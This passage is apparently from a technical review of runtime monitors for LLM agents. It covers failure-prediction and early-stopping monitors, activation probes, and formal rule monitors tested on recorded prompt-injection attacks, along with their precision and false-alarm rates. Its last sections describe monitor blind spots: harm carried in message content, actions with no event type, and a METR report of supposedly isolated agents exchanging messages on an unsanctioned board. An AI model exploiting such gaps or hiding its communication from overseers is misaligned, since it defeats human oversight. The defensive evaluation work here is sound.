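Cho and colleagues simulated a monitor that stops runs likely to fail. It replays each run through the learned state machine and applies two rules, one for the *cycle rate*, which measures how much the run repeats itself, and one for the number of different states visited. It also raises an alert if the agent stays in one state for five steps in a row. The thresholds come from the training runs.

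On SWE-agent, the monitor had a precision of 85.9%, a recall of 95.5% and an F1 of 0.904, and on average it raised its alert 32% of the way through the run. However, 84.3% of the runs failed, so a rule that flags every run has a higher F1, 0.914.

The paper does not report the false-positive rate, but its recall and precision figures give it, assuming the stated failure rate. Of the 400 test runs, 337 failed and 63 succeeded. With 95.5% recall, the monitor correctly flagged 322 failed runs. With 85.9% precision, it raised 322/0.859 = 375 alerts in total, so it also flagged 53 of the 63 successful runs, a false-positive rate of about 84%. If every alert had halted the run, the agent would have completed 10 tasks instead of 63.

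Now suppose the same monitor watched a more reliable agent that fails in only 5% of runs, with recall and false-positive rate unchanged. Its precision would be

0.955 × 0.05 / (0.955 × 0.05 + 0.84 × 0.95) = 0.06.

About 16 of every 17 alerts would be false.

Cho and colleagues also report results for the cycle rate alone at four thresholds. In this table, the shares of successful runs flagged and the last column come from the same arithmetic.

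| Rule | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Average time of alert | Precision if 5% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 95.5% | 84% | 32% of the run | 6% |
| Cycle rate above 0.750 | 85.2% | 71% | 39% | 6% |
| Cycle rate above 0.842 | 65.3% | 37% | 47% | 9% |
| Cycle rate above 0.917 | 38.9% | 10% | 63% | 18% |
| Cycle rate above 0.957 | 11.3% | 0% | 59% | uncertain |

So the cycle rate is informative, but a stricter threshold misses most failures and usually warns later. Cho and colleagues recommend the strictest threshold for automatic responses because it produced no false alarms. But the test included only 63 successful runs, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as 4.6% at 95% confidence. At that rate, precision would be about 11% for an agent that fails in 5% of runs.

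The results on other datasets are mixed. The paper gives the baseline for SWE-agent, and the other three can be calculated from its figures for how far precision exceeds the failure rate.

| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of flagging every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 85.9% | 95.5% | 0.904 | 0.914 |
| τ²-bench airline | 76.0% | 79.2% | 0.776 | 0.75 |
| τ²-bench retail | 31.0% | 60.0% | 0.409 | 0.49 |
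| SWE-smith | 16.0% | 100% | 0.276 | 0.28 |

The monitor beat the trivial rule only on airline tasks, where its average alert came 56% of the way through the run. On retail tasks, its alerts were slightly less accurate than random alerts.

### Predicting failure from whole and partial runs

F1 depends on the failure rate and on one threshold. The AUROC depends on neither. Cho and colleagues trained a classifier on features of each run, such as how often the agent visited each state, how many errors occurred there and how improbable its transitions were. These are the AUROCs on held-out runs:

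| Dataset | AUROC |
|---|---|
| τ²-bench telecom | 0.941 |
| WebArena | 0.903 |
| ATBench (safe and unsafe runs) | 0.894 |
| AgentNet | 0.890 |
| τ²-bench airline | 0.864 |
| SWE-agent | 0.799 |
| τ²-bench retail | 0.779 |
| OSWorld | 0.774 |
| SWE-smith | 0.703 |

These scores are much better than the AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.69 that Oh and colleagues found for token measures and stated confidence on τ²-bench. But the classifier reads the complete run, so its result comes too late to intervene. On SWE-agent, one of the most informative features is whether the agent ever submitted its work.

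A simpler classifier on partial SWE-agent runs reached 0.66 after a quarter of the run, 0.73 after half and 0.77 at the end. The quarter mark is the checkpoint closest to the average time of the early-stopping monitor's alerts, so 0.66 is the fairer figure for its early warnings. Even 0.66 may be optimistic, because the quarter mark depends on the run's total length, which isn't available to a live monitor. Failed runs were longer on average, so their first quarters contain more steps on average, and features that count visits can pick up this difference.

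The state machine itself contributed less than one might infer from the main results. On SWE-agent, a classifier that used only the sequence of activities, with no state machine, had an AUROC of 0.793. Features computed per state, which also include message lengths and error rates, gave 0.813, and run length alone gave 0.659.

The τ²-bench scores may also partly reflect which tasks are hard. Four language models attempted the same tasks, and Cho and colleagues split the runs at random, so attempts at one task can appear in both the training and the test set. They also tested predictors on runs from a different model than the one they were trained on. These predictors averaged 0.786 across the three τ²-bench domains, with the worst pair of models at 0.54, compared with an average of 0.877 when the model was the same.

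Cho and colleagues also compared their features with ProbGuard. Across five datasets, their features averaged 0.817 and ProbGuard averaged 0.641. The datasets have no hand-written safety predicates, so the researchers used the name of the last activity as ProbGuard's state. The comparison shows that ProbGuard needs its predicates, but it doesn't measure how well ProbGuard predicts failure with them.

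### Limiting the number of good runs lost

An engineer can instead start by deciding how many successful runs the monitor may stop. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) does this with probes, simple classifiers that read the language model's internal activations. The user sets the share of successful runs that must pass all the early checks, and the software divides the permitted stops among the checks. For example, if five checks together may stop 10% of successful runs, each could stop 2%.

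When the target was to keep 90% of successful runs, stopping runs early saved 60.2% of the generated tokens on TextCraft and 54.9% on WebShop, two agent benchmarks, in the best settings. With a 95% target, it saved 45.0% and 41.5%. The share of successful runs kept was within one standard deviation of the target in all 24 combinations tested. The method requires access to the model's activations, which companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide.

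*BAGEN* (2026) tests a simpler rule that stops a run when the model itself predicts that it can't finish the task. Depending on the model, the rule saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most tokens but also had the most *false aborts* (stopped runs that would have succeeded), at 6.6%.

A stopping rule may perform badly because of the rule itself or because of the predictor it relies on. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) separates these causes by comparing several stopping rules on the same predictor. For the code-review team, the engineer could compare a fixed threshold with one that becomes stricter as the merge approaches, using the same risk estimate for both.

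These methods aim to save computation, and wrongly letting a run continue wastes only some tokens. Missing a harmful action does far more harm, and harmful actions are usually rarer than failed tasks. *StepShield* (2026) calculates precision for a test set in which 8.1% of runs are "rogue". A language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones, so about 60% of its alerts were correct. A set of fixed patterns had fairly similar recall, at 86%, but it flagged 78% of the harmless runs, so only 9% of its alerts were correct.

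### Formal rules on recorded attacks

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a paper for a security workshop in November 2026, applies formal monitors to runs that others had recorded. Its software converts each run into a sequence of typed events and feeds it to the monitor without running any agent. Five general rules each require approval before one type of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out or operating a device.

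The main test uses AgentDojo's recordings of GPT-4o. The monitor flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). With so few harmless runs, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is 22.0% to 37.8%. If one run in 100 were a successful attack, only about one alert in 42 would be correct. According to the study, the general rules are suitable for selecting runs for human review but not for blocking actions.

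The averages hide large differences between types of task:

| AgentDojo tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Workspace | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

The monitor flagged almost every banking attack because it flagged almost every payment.

In STAC, the monitor flagged the final harmful action in 347 of 483 cases (71.8%). Two other formal monitors, DejaVu and the formally verified VeriMon, flagged the same number, as did the researchers' own reference program. This agreement is good evidence that the programs apply the rules correctly, but it doesn't show whether the rules are good. STAC contains only attacks, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

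The most important baseline is a keyword list. AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, so a rule such as "no payment without an earlier approval" flags every payment. A program that searched tool names for words such as "transfer" would flag the same payments, so temporal logic contributed nothing to the 70.1%.

Rules that use earlier data, such as the banking rule that exempts known payees, do better than keywords. A similar rule for office tasks flags an email only if no earlier tool result listed the recipient as a contact. This refinement cut the rule's alerts on harmless runs from 15.2% to 10.9%, while the share of successful attacks flagged fell only from 42.5% to 39.2%. Across the harmless runs of all the models in AgentDojo, the two refined rules removed 112 false alarms and added none.

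Alert timing limits the possible responses. In 52.4% of AgentDojo's successful attacks, an alert came before the final harmful call, with a median lead of one tool call. In another 17.7%, it came only at the harmful call itself, which is useful if the monitor can hold the call back. The remaining 29.9% triggered no alert. MonPoly added little overhead, processing at least 52,000 events per second and using at most 14 megabytes of memory.

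### What happens after a block

Recorded runs can't show how an agent reacts to an intervention. If the monitor had blocked a payment to an attacker, the agent might have finished the user's task safely, tried another payment or given up. For the same reason, a false-alarm rate of 29.3% doesn't mean that 29.3% of harmless tasks would fail. Only a live test can show whether blocking a merge in the code-review team would lead to a new round of tests or to the same proposal repeated endlessly.

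A replay is also limited to the events in its recordings. The study examined 1,980 runs of τ-bench, in which a simulated user converses with the agent, and found that the user gave permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5% of them. The figure was 0% in AgentDojo and 0.6% in STAC. Conversations like τ-bench's could therefore be used to test rules about approvals meaningfully, but τ-bench has no labels for attacks.

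None of these tests involves a team. AgentDojo and STAC contain only single-agent runs. All the multi-agent runs in Who_and_When failed, so the dataset has no successful runs to compare them with. A team test would also have to vary message delays and order, and record what the other agents do after the monitor stops one of them.

### Harm outside the modelled events

A monitor can react only to events in its model, and a harmful run may show nothing unusual in those events. Of the failed SWE-agent runs, 56% belonged to a group that averaged 29 steps and nearly always ended with an ordinary submission. The other 44% were much longer and tended to get stuck in editing loops. A strict limit on the cycle rate mainly finds the runs stuck in loops. The learned state machine also accepts any harmful run made of familiar pairs of events, as it did with the untested merge.

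Some harm lies in the content of a message. On R-Judge, a collection of 571 safe and unsafe agent records, the five general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involved problems such as leaked private information or dangerous advice, which do not change the order of tool calls. In the code-review team, the Security agent could publish the details of an unfixed vulnerability in a routine comment. Detecting this requires a check on the text, and such checks make errors too.

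Other actions have no event type. The 136 STAC cases that the monitor missed ended in actions outside its five categories, such as changes to a calendar or a spam filter. An engineer can find some of these gaps before deployment by listing every tool the agents may use and checking that each has an event type. A tool can also be assigned the wrong type. In a sample of 54 hand-labelled tool names, the study's keywords gave the correct category for 47.

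Agents can also communicate outside the log. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. If a monitor relies on causal order, an unrecorded message can make two events look concurrent although one influenced the other. For example, two reviews that look independent may both rest on a single opinion.

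Adding more rules to check the same log can't fix this. The engineer needs records that the agents and their framework don't produce, such as the repository's own history, the file system's access log and the network traffic. If the repository shows five merges and the team's log shows four, the monitor has missed one, whatever its verdict was.
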